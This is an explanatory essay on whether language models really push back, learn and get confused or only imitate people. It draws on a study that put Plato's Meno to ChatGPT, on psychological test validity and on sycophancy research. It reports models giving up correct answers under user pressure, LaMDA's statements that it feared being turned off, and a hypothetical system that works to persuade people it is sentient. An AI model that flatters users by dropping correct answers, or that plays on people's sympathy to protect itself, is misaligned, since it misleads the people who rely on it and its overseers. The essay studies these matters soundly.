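# Do language models push back, learn and get confused as people do, or only write as if they did?

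## What does it mean to say that a model pushes back, learns or gets confused?

Large language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what is likely to follow the text so far. People often describe them in words made for human minds, saying that a chatbot pushed back, learned something or got confused. It is hard to settle whether these words are accurate, because developers train the models on text by people, which is full of people arguing, learning and misunderstanding one another.

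A small 2025 study, *An exploration into the nature of ChatGPT's mathematical knowledge*, records all three kinds of behaviour in a single conversation. Nadav Marco, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and David Yellin College of Education, and Andreas Stylianides, a professor of mathematics education at Cambridge, gave ChatGPT-4 a geometry lesson that is about 2,400 years old.

### Plato's lesson, put to ChatGPT

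The lesson comes from Plato's dialogue *Meno* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Socrates draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet, then asks an uneducated boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says they would be twice as long. Socrates has him count the resulting area, which is sixteen square feet. The boy then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates eventually leads him to the diagonal. A square with side *s* has a diagonal of length √2·*s*, so the square on that diagonal has area 2*s*², exactly double. Socrates takes this as evidence that learning is recollection. Marco and Stylianides drew on this idea to ask whether ChatGPT would recall its mathematics or generate it.

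According to the University of Cambridge, they expected recall. Plato's text is so well known that ChatGPT ought to have recognised the questions and recited Socrates' solution. (Live Science's *Scientists asked ChatGPT to solve a math problem* has it the other way round, with the researchers doubting that the solution was in the training text at all. Cambridge's version is the more believable one, since ChatGPT could describe Plato's solution perfectly well when they asked about it.)

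When the researchers had worked through Socrates' opening questions and reached the problem of doubling the square, ChatGPT proposed multiplying the side by √2, an algebraic method unknown in Plato's time, instead of reciting Plato's solution. They tried to lead it into the boy's mistake, but failed. When they complained that its answer was only an approximation, it kept to algebra. Their complaint was weak, because √2·*s* is exactly the length of the diagonal and only the decimal expansion of √2 is approximate. ChatGPT produced the diagonal construction after they told it they were disappointed that, for all its training, it could not give an "elegant and exact" answer. Tony Phillips, a mathematician at Stony Brook University, discusses the study in the American Mathematical Society's *Tony’s Take October 2025* (2025) and quotes ChatGPT's remark that it "should have emphasized" this method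 earlier.

The researchers next asked ChatGPT to double the area of a rectangle measuring two units by three while keeping its proportions. It went back to algebra and scaled both sides by √2. The researchers asked whether "your beautiful solution with the diagonal" could be adapted. ChatGPT correctly answered that the diagonal of a rectangle cannot be used to double it, but wrongly concluded that no geometric solution was available. The rectangle's diagonal has length √13 (about 3.61), while the doubled rectangle needs sides of 2√2 (about 2.83) and 3√2 (about 4.24). These are the lengths of the diagonals of squares drawn on the original rectangle's short and long sides, so placing those two diagonals at a right angle gives the sides of the doubled rectangle.

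The researchers then taught ChatGPT this construction, a step that Phillips describes but Cambridge's account leaves out. Finally, they asked it to double a triangle. It started with algebra again, and after more prompting explained how to double an equilateral triangle using the technique they had just shown it.

Marco called the behaviour "learner-like", but he and Stylianides stressed that language models do not think as humans do or "work things out". According to The Jerusalem Post, the two also stressed that they had only interacted with the chatbot and could not observe what went on inside it.

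### Improvisation, or the next line of a tutorial

On one reading, ChatGPT improvised from what it knew. Stylianides argued that a system only recalling from memory would almost certainly have gone straight to the square on the diagonal. Marco argued that the false claim about the rectangle had a "vanishingly small" chance of coming from ChatGPT's existing knowledge, so ChatGPT must have improvised it from the earlier discussion of the square. A pupil who has just learned one method using diagonals might well apply it too broadly in the same way.

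The other reading is that ChatGPT supplied likely next lines for a tutorial. Modern writing about doubling an area probably uses algebra far more often than Plato's diagram, so we should expect algebra first. A tutor who says he is disappointed and wants something "elegant and exact" has all but asked for the classical construction. Mentioning "your beautiful solution with the diagonal" while discussing a rectangle also makes ChatGPT very likely to write about the rectangle's diagonal.

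Stylianides' argument rules out the recitation of one famous passage, but not prediction, because a program that predicts text draws on everything it has absorbed about areas, not only on the passage the question most resembles. Marco's argument has a similar gap. Language models constantly write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, so a new sentence, even a new mistake, is weak evidence of a pupil's kind of reasoning. Phillips treats the rectangle as a failure of recall, in which ChatGPT found no geometric solution because its training data contained none. He does accept ChatGPT's answer on the triangle as knowledge it gained from the conversation. That seems partly right, since the earlier turns plainly changed the later answer. But text that has just explained a method also tends to go on to apply it, so the second reading accounts for the change too.

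More conversations would have helped, up to a point. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompts might have produced a different conversation the next day. For this reason, *Jais 3* (2026) ran each of its Arabic-centred models three times on every test. Almost 90% of the scores moved by less than a point, but those are averages over many questions, and on one test of only 100 questions the scores had a standard deviation of up to 4.2 points. A tutorial with three problems is a much smaller sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes between 10.56% and 33.70% of the variance in 12,000 answers to chance differences between runs of one model on one prompt. The task was to think of uses for plastic bottles, and the share may well be different for geometry. Answers can also change with the wording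 of a question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats correctness as a distribution over equivalent phrasings, because accuracy on a single phrasing can hide this variation.

The conversation also lacked a control. When the researchers expressed disappointment, they changed both the emotional pressure and the description of the answer they wanted. A second conversation with only "Are you sure?" there could have separated the two effects. No group of pupils faced the same prompts, and the human side of the comparison is one boy in a written dialogue. ChatGPT-4 is a system of the 2023 generation, so its habits are weak evidence about how its successors behave. Even a thousand repetitions would only establish how often the behaviour occurs, and almost any rate would be consistent with both readings.

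### How a model comes to produce its text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using a very large number of adjustable values called weights.

Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining. They feed the model an enormous body of mostly human text and, at each position, adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. It contains no term for truth or understanding. But some text, such as the next line of a worked sum, is hard to predict without doing the work that produced it, and there the penalty favours any internal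 computation that gets the sum right. Much of the disagreement about models is about how often that happens.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue any text in any voice. In post-training, developers train it further, typically on sample replies and on ratings of its own replies, until it answers as a helpful assistant. This can make the model more likely to defend an answer or more likely to apologise for it, which complicates any comparison with people. When a model politely backs down, that may be due more to what raters liked than to anything in the pretraining text.

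Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but its context changes. The context is all the text available to the model when it computes the next token, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. When ChatGPT carried the construction over from the rectangle to the triangle, its weights did not change. The construction was earlier in the conversation, and a new conversation would have started without it. Researchers call this kind of improvement in-context learning.

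To write a reply, the program chooses a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Replies usually stay the same from run to run if the program always takes the most probable token, but differ if it draws at random.

Researchers can also use the probabilities directly. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave multiple-choice questions to four small models whose internal values anyone can inspect. He placed the words "The answer is (" after each question and read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. He took the most probable letter as the model's answer and its probability as the model's confidence. This confidence can differ from verbal confidence, which is the model's statement in words of how sure it is. Marco and Stylianides did not have the probabilities and worked only from the words.

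### What researchers count as each behaviour

Pushback means keeping or defending an answer, or refusing to go along, when the other party objects or insists. Lee uses the word for the user's objection, so his results need some restating to fit this definition. His test has the same basic form as most work on the subject. The model answers a question, the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the model replies freely, and the researcher checks its answer again.

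A changed answer is not necessarily a bad sign. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right at first, abandons a share *k* of those right answers after the objection, and repairs a share *c* of the wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

One of Lee's models, Qwen3-4B, first answered 66.0% of a set of general-knowledge and academic questions correctly. When it had room for a full reply to an objection, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, a net gain of 5.7 percentage points. Counting only the abandoned answers would have made it look too ready to give in. When Lee cut the replies off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. His models are small, the largest with 8 billion weights, and he used a single wording of the objection, so the figures may not carry over to larger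 systems. But in a model of any size, the net change in accuracy depends on both the right answers it abandons and the wrong ones it corrects.

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user, or gives up a correct answer, because the user wants it to and not because of new evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) separates these two causes by comparing a model's answers to a neutral version of each question with its answers to versions that add unsupported pressure, relevant information, or both. A model counts as sycophantic if it adopts the user's unsupported wrong answer, and as stubborn if it keeps its original answer although the supplied information supports a different one. That information is deliberately false, so a model counted as stubborn may have kept a correct answer. The Cambridge account calls ChatGPT's attachment to √2 stubborn, but by this standard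 it wasn't, because the answer was correct and the researchers had given ChatGPT no evidence against it.

Pushback also comes in degrees. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models requests for reading or search terms in five languages, each containing a false statement. The models disputed the statement in 65.3% of their replies, but 29.4% of all replies mixed dispute with affirmation, and a phrase such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" is easy to miss. A single challenge may also be too short a test. *SPINE* (2026) extends the conversation to as many as 25 turns and fits each new challenge to the model's last reply, much as Marco and Stylianides did by hand.

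In experiments that compare models with people, learning means making fewer errors as trials or examples accumulate. Researchers plot performance against the number of trials and call the result a learning curve. Two learners can reach the same final score, one by slow improvement and the other by a sudden jump, and the curve shows the difference. The triangle example gives only one point on such a curve: with prompting, ChatGPT could reuse a method it had just been shown. Researchers would need a series of problems to find out how many examples it needed, or how far from the original case it could apply the method. The model also keeps the method only as long as the text stays in its context, whereas a pupil who learns it on Monday may still remember it on Friday.

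Confusion is the hardest of the three to define because the everyday word refers to a feeling. Researchers look for outward signs, such as errors, slowing, rereading or lowered confidence, at places where the material is misleading. A wrong answer to a question that is merely difficult isn't enough to show confusion. But if people and models make an error where the material contains a lure, and do better on a matched version without it, the error is at least partly due to the lure. In the *Meno*, for example, the phrase "twice the size" leads the boy to answer "twice the side".

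Plato also distinguishes two states that a count of errors would treat as the same. At first the boy is wrong and sure of himself. After his second failure he still doesn't know the answer, but he knows that he doesn't, and Socrates thinks him better off. Lowered confidence would identify only the second state. ChatGPT's claim about the rectangle looks more like the first, a flat assertion prompted by a misleading mention of the diagonal, though its wording alone doesn't show the probability the model assigned to it. Even high confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer. Lee found that after the objection, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

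### The two accounts

These definitions cover only behaviour, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about what produces it. According to the imitation account, a model behaves like a person because it reproduces patterns in human text, without the capacity that produces the behaviour in people. On this account, ChatGPT wrote like a pupil who applies a trick too widely because the conversation had made such a line likely, and nothing in it functioned as a pupil's understanding of the trick does.

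According to the cognition account, the behaviour comes from internal processes that serve the same function as the human capacity, whatever they consist of and however training produced them. If so, ChatGPT had some usable representation of the diagonal method for the square and wrongly applied it to the rectangle, much as a pupil would.

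## Why does passing a behavioural test not show that the capacity is there?

The imitation account and the cognition account differ on what happens inside a model, so a natural next step is to give the model a test that psychologists already use on people. The argument would be that people who have a certain capacity pass the test, and the model passes it too, so the model has the capacity.

Passing a test that people with a capacity pass doesn't prove that a language model has the capacity, just as living in the sea doesn't prove that an animal is a whale. But a lot of good reasoning has this form. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash diagnoses measles, and is usually right if few people without measles have that rash. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often a test-taker *without* the capacity would pass, and testing people who have the capacity, however many of them,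 doesn't measure that rate.

### How much a pass is worth

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that before any testing we think there is a 20% chance that a model has some capacity, and that a system with the capacity passes the test 90% of the time. Let *f* be the chance that a system without the capacity passes anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives

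P(capacity | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × *f*).

If *f* is 5%, the result is 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. If *f* is 80%, it is 0.18/0.82, or about 22%, which is hardly more than we started with. The model's answers could be identical in both cases.

Psychologists can roughly estimate *f* for people by, for example, giving a memory test to patients with amnesia and seeing how many pass. Nobody has a comparable group of language models that everyone agrees lack understanding. The two accounts also imply different values of *f*. On the imitation account, absorbing enough human text will get a system through most tests of this kind, so *f* is high. Someone who holds the cognition account may think *f* is low, at least for hard tests. Both sides can see a model pass the same test and keep their view, so the useful arguments are about *f*.

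More tests would help if each gave independent evidence. When *f* is 80%, each pass multiplies the odds that the system has the capacity by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so ten independent passes would raise the probability from 20% to about 45%. But if the same training text would let a system without the capacity pass all ten, the passes are not independent, and the last nine add much less than this calculation assumes.

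### What psychologists mean by a valid test

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was working out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are fairly easy to check. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks can see later whether the high scorers do the job well. A test of proneness to anxiety can't be checked this way, because nobody observes the trait directly. Two committee members set out what to do in such cases in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). They used the word "construct" for the unobserved attribute a test is supposed to measure. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of that attribute.

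Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the idea with an imaginary test X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is all we need if we only want to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider that X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat more over exams. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly painful shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or career aims. Ambition is a poor explanation of these results, so we can fairly safely reject it.

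For a language model, the rival explanation is that it has learned from a great deal of text in which people behave this way. This is much harder to rule out than ambition, because it predicts most of the same results as the capacity. For example, text by and about anxious people presumably also links anxiety with tension and poor concentration.

According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers strictly speaking validate a principle for drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself. The same questions can therefore support a sound inference about schoolchildren and a poor one about a chatbot. Samuel Messick took the idea further. His *Validity* (1987) treats all validity as construct validity, and his *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". If he is right, we should ask how well the evidence supports a particular conclusion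 from a language model's score, rather than simply whether the test is valid for language models.

A score can mislead because the test covers too little of the construct, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation, or because something else affects the score, a construct-irrelevant influence. A test of pushback could easily have both faults. Suppose researchers test whether a model sticks to answers it has good reason to give by asking "Are you sure?" once. This covers only a small part of the construct, since it leaves out how the model responds when the user offers a good argument. The score also depends on post-training, which can change how firmly a model defends its answers without changing how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

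Cronbach and Meehl describe how researchers measured empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the judge saw people in general, so a good score did not prove that the judge had learned anything from observing that person. A language model has learned a great deal about people in general, so a similar test would overstate its ability to understand a particular person.

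They also discuss coaching. A test whose scores rise with coaching can still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves the pupil's schoolwork, but it is a poor one if only the score improves. Pretraining resembles coaching on a gigantic scale, and it isn't obvious in advance whether it improves the capacity or only the score. A model that has seen a million worked sums may have become able to do sums, or may do well only on sums like those it saw. The comparison suggests looking for improvement on tasks that need the same capacity but look quite different from the training text.

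### From a single test to a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl thought a construct gets its meaning from the laws it appears in. They called the system of these laws a nomological network. The laws may link constructs to one another, constructs to things we can observe, or observations to one another. At least some must involve observations, or the construct has no place in science.

Temperature is their best example. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in line with the feeling, that different observers agree on the reading, and that it gives nearly constant melting points. Later, physicists developed a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer more than their hands. Confidence in a psychological test can grow in a similar way, although the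 networks in psychology are far less developed.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that claims about language models need the same support. Researchers usually start with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a scoring rule, and then describe a high score as "reasoning" or "theory of mind". Freiesleben wants them to start with the network. For reasoning, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number series at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top.

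Researchers would then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, checking that the questions represent each task properly and are independent of the models under test, and that separate benchmarks for one task give similar results. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores. Finally, they would compare scores across many models to see whether reasoning rises with working memory, as it does in people, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Freiesleben mentions studies in which models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Such a result means that the benchmarks are flawed or that the human network doesn't fit the model, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

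This is clearly better than relying on one score, but it may not be able to distinguish imitation from cognition, because human text also contains many of the relations in the network. Freiesleben discusses a related objection by the psychologist Denny Borsboom. Borsboom holds that correlations are never enough, because a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

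Freiesleben replies that this asks too much in the case of language models. Researchers who study their internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular place or adding numbers, and have not yet shown how internal structures produce something as broad as reasoning. He thinks agreement between the network and the data partly justifies using psychological words about models. We should also expect to see systematic correlations if a causal structure does exist.

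That defence is reasonable for someone who wants to predict which model will be good at filling in tax forms. The cognition account, however, is a claim about what causes the behaviour. A well-tested network can make that claim more probable, but Borsboom is right that it doesn't settle the cause. The dispute over Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, is partly about whether a broad enough match with human behaviour can settle it.

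### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this difficulty with human text the gaming problem, in an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel (YFile, 2023). In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. If a person said this, it would be evidence of fear. But LaMDA was trained on text full of descriptions of feelings that human readers find believable, and its designers built it to write what a person might write. We should expect it to write such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they aren't useful evidence that it did. Gaming in this sense doesn't require an intention to deceive.

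The essay also describes a robotic patient at Imperial College London that has no language. It registers pressure and shows a pained face, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. Although a pained face is a good sign of pain in a human patient, it is no sign of pain in the robot, because the designers programmed the expression without any of what normally causes it.

Researchers who study animals also rely on behaviour, and Andrews and Birch think this is justified. An octopus or a crab has not learned from human text, so pain is a good explanation if it nurses its wounds and gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus only when the stimulus is bad enough. In *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch (2024) states the assumption behind this method: the markers together are much more likely in a sentient creature than in one that isn't. In the terms of the worked example,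 *f* is low for the whole list of markers even if it is high for any one of them. A long and varied list makes rival explanations less likely for animals, but for a language model a single cause, the training text, could account for the entire list. Birch also considers a system that aims to persuade us it is sentient, and compares it to a company that fakes environmental virtue because it knows what customers look for.

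Some of this also applies to pushback, learning and confusion. People hesitate in writing, apologise, say "wait, let me reconsider" and admit that they are lost, so a model can acquire all these expressions from text. Text also contains common mistakes, which teachers and psychologists have recorded for centuries. In the *Meno*, for example, a slave boy tries to double the area of a square by doubling its side. A model that does the same may have been misled in the same way as the boy, or it may be repeating a well-known mistake.

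The argument is weaker for correct answers to new problems. A robot can display a pained face without anything like pain inside it, but a program can't reliably give the correct product of two long numbers it has never seen together without some process that multiplies them. According to the cognition account, what matters is whether the process does the same work, so calling a system's multiplication "fake" means little if it gets enough new cases right. Sentience is different, because however well a system behaves, we can still sensibly ask whether it feels anything.

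Success on new problems gives the cognition account some support, but only a limited amount, because a model can solve many new problems with a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Even if the model has a general ability to solve problems, that ability may work quite differently from the human one. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any child, but we learn little from it about how children learn to multiply or why they make mistakes.

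Susan Schneider, a philosopher who works on machine consciousness, explains models' claims to have feelings in a way that credits the models with quite a lot of cognition. Daily Nous' *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* sets out her "error theory", on which models say they feel because training on human data has given them conceptual frameworks like ours. She adds that they develop capabilities such as theory of mind, the ability to track what others think, and that these allow them to mimic our beliefs about ourselves. One can therefore accept that the gaming problem makes a model's testimony about its feelings unreliable and still think that its concepts function much as ours do.

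### Keeping the relevant text away from the system

If exposure to human text makes a behavioural test unreliable, one remedy is to test a system that hasn't had that exposure. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner devised a consciousness test in which a machine answers questions such as whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program, or how it would feel if its mind switched bodies with someone else's. They assume that such questions are easy for anyone who has conscious experience and hard for a system that doesn't. But ChatGPT can produce good answers whether or not it has conscious experience. So Schneider proposes testing a language model when developers have trained it only on a small, curated set of data, before they train it on the wider internet, as FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test Featured in Vox* reports.

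One objection is that such a system could not understand the test. To understand a question about surviving deletion, it needs some grasp of what it is to survive, to be someone and to have a mind. Language models learn what words mean from text, and the experimenters have to remove the text that would teach them these words. If they leave in enough for the questions to make sense, a sceptic can reply that the remaining text also contained the answers. Almost everything people write contains some information about what it is like to be a person, even when it never mentions consciousness.

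To illustrate this drawback with the invented numbers from before, suppose that curation lowers *f* from 80% to 5%, as intended, but also leaves a system that has the capacity with only a 10% chance of understanding the questions well enough to pass. A pass would then raise the probability that the system has the capacity from 20% to 33%, and a failure would lower it to about 19%. We would almost certainly see a failure and learn almost nothing from it.

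Restricting the training text looks more promising for narrow questions about cognition. Researchers could train a small model on text with plenty of ordinary language and arithmetic but no discussion of doubling squares, and see whether it still makes the boy's mistake. They would have to train the model from scratch and search the text carefully for disguised versions of the problem. But removing one geometry problem is much easier than removing everything people have revealed about their inner lives, and the model would still be able to understand the question.

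### When a model fails the test

Failing a test does not show that the capacity is missing, either. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity itself, from performance, what someone manages to do on a particular occasion. A child who can add may still fail an addition test because she misreads the instructions. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about a test of mathematical competence. If we watch the students and find that many misread the questions, we have to interpret low scores differently. They also mention the Navy Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test that turned out to draw on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning, so someone could do badly on it and still be excellent at one of the two.

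Language models have performance limits too, including some that a person taking the same test would not face. A model receives words as tokens rather than letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word for reasons that have little to do with its ability to count. Some models also need room to write out intermediate steps. Testing Qwen3-4B only with Lee's shortened replies would have shown no gain from reconsidering its answers.

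How much a failure counts depends on how often a capable system would pass. In the first version of the worked example, capable systems pass 90% of the time and *f* is 5%, so a failure lowers the probability that the capacity is there from 20% to under 3%. If awkward wording causes capable systems to pass only half the time, a failure lowers it only to about 12%.

This is easy to abuse, because an enthusiast could treat every pass as a sign of competence and every failure as a problem of performance, and a sceptic could do the reverse. Cronbach and Meehl say a prediction can fail because the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test of the theory. They let researchers choose among these explanations, but anyone who changes the theory or the test to fit a bad result must check the new version on fresh data. Similarly, if someone claims that the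 wording confused a language model, they should predict that its score will recover when researchers simplify the wording without hinting at the answer, and test that. By that standard, ChatGPT's success with the square, which came only after a broad hint, is poor evidence that the diagonal was within its competence all along.

It also matters what kind of change makes a model fail. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, cites several studies in which trivial changes, such as paraphrasing a question or replacing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Such failures are harder to excuse as performance errors than a child's misreading, because a child who can work out how many apples Tom has left can normally do it for Anna too. If a new name is enough to make a model fail, the failure casts doubt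 on its earlier passes, which may have depended on the familiar wording. Long instructions or a lack of space to work are better excuses, because they would hamper many capable people too.

### Do human tests keep their meaning when models take them?

In human testing, many of the assumptions behind a score are so safe that nobody states them. Usually the test-taker has not read the answer key, or thousands of discussions of the questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the need to state such assumptions in a short formula,

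*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M*(*F*) stands for the scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for the additional assumptions, and *I* for the conclusion. The most modest conclusion is that a model would do about as well on further questions of the same kind. Even this normally requires that the test questions are independent of the models, that they are a fair sample, and that there are enough of them. To get from there to "the model can reason", researchers need further assumptions about what the questions measure, and evidence for each.

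The recent evidence on psychological tests is thin, and some of it is about old models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a questionnaire about shopping on Amazon. Respondents rate their agreement with each of 13 statements from 1 to 7. Five statements are meant to measure how useful respondents find Amazon's product recommendations, four how easy they find the recommendations to use, and four whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon.

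The models' answers varied too little between runs for statistical analysis, so Li and colleagues started each run with a random statement and a random rating. The model then rated the other statements in random order, with all the earlier ratings in its context.

Li and colleagues checked whether responses to statements meant to measure the same attitude correlated (convergent validity), whether different attitudes remained distinguishable (discriminant validity), whether the answers had predictive validity, and whether their overall pattern matched the one in people. All four models generally met these criteria, except that LLaMA-2 fell short on convergent validity. The stronger models did better than the weaker ones. Li and colleagues take this as support for using psychometric methods to evaluate models, particularly their psychological reasoning (their grasp of what people think, feel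 and intend).

The result is fairly convincing evidence that the models had picked up how these attitudes are related in people. Part of the agreement may come from the procedure, since a model that only kept its answers in line with the ratings already in its context would also produce correlated answers. But one of the statements is "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon." The models had never bought anything from Amazon, yet their answers had much of the statistical structure that psychologists look for in a good measure of the intention to buy. So answers can have this structure when the attribute is absent, and the standard validity statistics, calculated from models' answers alone, can't show whether it is present.

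Kearns found a different problem with ability tests. Psychologists who give many tests to many people often use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together. They commonly interpret these factors as abilities. Kearns applied the method to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, and found that the dominant factor appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size. Larger models do better on most tests, so their scores rise together. Psychologists never had to allow for this because people don't vary in size a hundredfold, as models do.

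This shows that a pattern which counts as evidence of an ability in people has another possible explanation in models. Large models might still do better on everything because they have more of a general ability. To address the problem, Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method based on size trends. So researchers may be able to adapt the human methods, even if they can't use them unchanged. Newer and better systems would produce different scores, but both problems would remain because they come from how researchers interpret scores.

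### Are tests of people and animals any better?

A defender of the cognition account can reply that the same argument would count against attributing understanding to people. We never observe another person's understanding either, and psychologists' tests are often poorly validated. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test their measures against a nomological network, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. If psychologists may still attribute traits to people on such evidence, it seems unfair to hold language models to a higher standard.

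The reply is right about the quality of the tests. A claim that one group of students has more of some trait than another is no stronger than the validation of the scale used to measure it, and many such claims deserve more doubt than they get. It would also be unreasonable to demand more certainty about models than anyone has about people.

But psychologists mostly use these tests to find out how much of something a person has, or which of two people has more. They rarely need a test to establish that healthy adults can remember or learn at all. We already have strong grounds for believing that, because other people have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. Suppose we are 95% sure that a person has some basic capacity before the test. With an *f* of 80%, a pass only raises that to about 96%, which does no harm because nobody was relying on the test. We start far less sure about a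 model, so most of the evidence has to come from the test.

When psychologists need to detect a missing capacity, they can sometimes check the test on people who lack it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Porteus did this with his maze test. Patients who had had brain operations did worse on the maze but not on ordinary verbal tests, so he argued that the maze was the better measure of the ability to plan. Animal researchers start with less to go on, since an octopus is not much like us, but they can rule out human text as an explanation for its behaviour.

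This difference in standards isn't a prejudice against machines. If a computer reproduced an animal's brain neuron by neuron and showed the same signs of pain as the animal, Andrews and Birch would see good reason to take the possibility of pain seriously. They don't think it matters that the computer is made of silicon.

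## Do models keep and give up their answers under pressure as people do?

Pushback is the easiest of the three behaviours to compare with human data, because psychologists have measured for decades how people respond to disagreement.

The best-known experiments are Solomon Asch's, from the 1950s. A participant joined seven to nine other people for what Asch presented as a test of vision. Everyone had to say aloud which of three lines matched a target line, and the right answer was obvious. The others were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that participants went along with the wrong answer on about 32% of these trials, but on only about 5.5% when one of the others gave the correct answer. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people conformed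 58% of the time when the wrong answers came from their own group and 8% when they came from outsiders.

People who receive advice in private tend to make the opposite error and change their answers too little. In a typical experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. Psychologists calculate the weight of advice by dividing how far the participant moved by the gap between the two initial estimates. Someone who dates an event to 1800, hears 1840 and settles on 1812 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. The average weight is usually below 0.5, even when the adviser is as good as the participant and moving halfway would be more accurate.

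People also think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. In one experiment, participants first made a two-way choice about the direction of a field of moving dots, then estimated the exact direction. Their first choice strongly biased their estimates, although the dots were the same.

### An adviser that did not exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) looked for both tendencies in language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They concentrated on Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model whose output probabilities researchers can read. In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers spaced the options so that the model chose correctly about 75% of the time.

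In the second turn, the model saw advice supposedly from another language model trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy on this task. The researchers had written the advice themselves, so that it agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer blanked out as "xx". The stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance, to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers also either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Combining these options gave 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

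Nobody can run this experiment on people, because a person who has just answered a question remembers the answer. Gemma's only record of its first answer was the text in its context, so blanking out the answer removed the record. The researchers still had the probabilities from the first turn, so they could compare the model's earlier confidence with what it did next.

They calculated confidence from the raw score *x* that the model gave to each option:

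confidence in option *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ/τ).

With τ = 1, this is the model's ordinary output probability. Kumaran and colleagues used τ = 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 separate questions. If one option scores 3.3 higher than the other, its ordinary probability is 96%, but its adjusted confidence is 73%.

Gemma's second answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With the answer visible, Gemma never switched after agreement or no advice, but switched 39.2% of the time after disagreement. Hiding the answer raised that rate to 85.0%. Some of the switches with the answer hidden were noise, since the averages imply that Gemma gave a different answer about 12% of the time when the prompt contained neither its first answer nor any advice.

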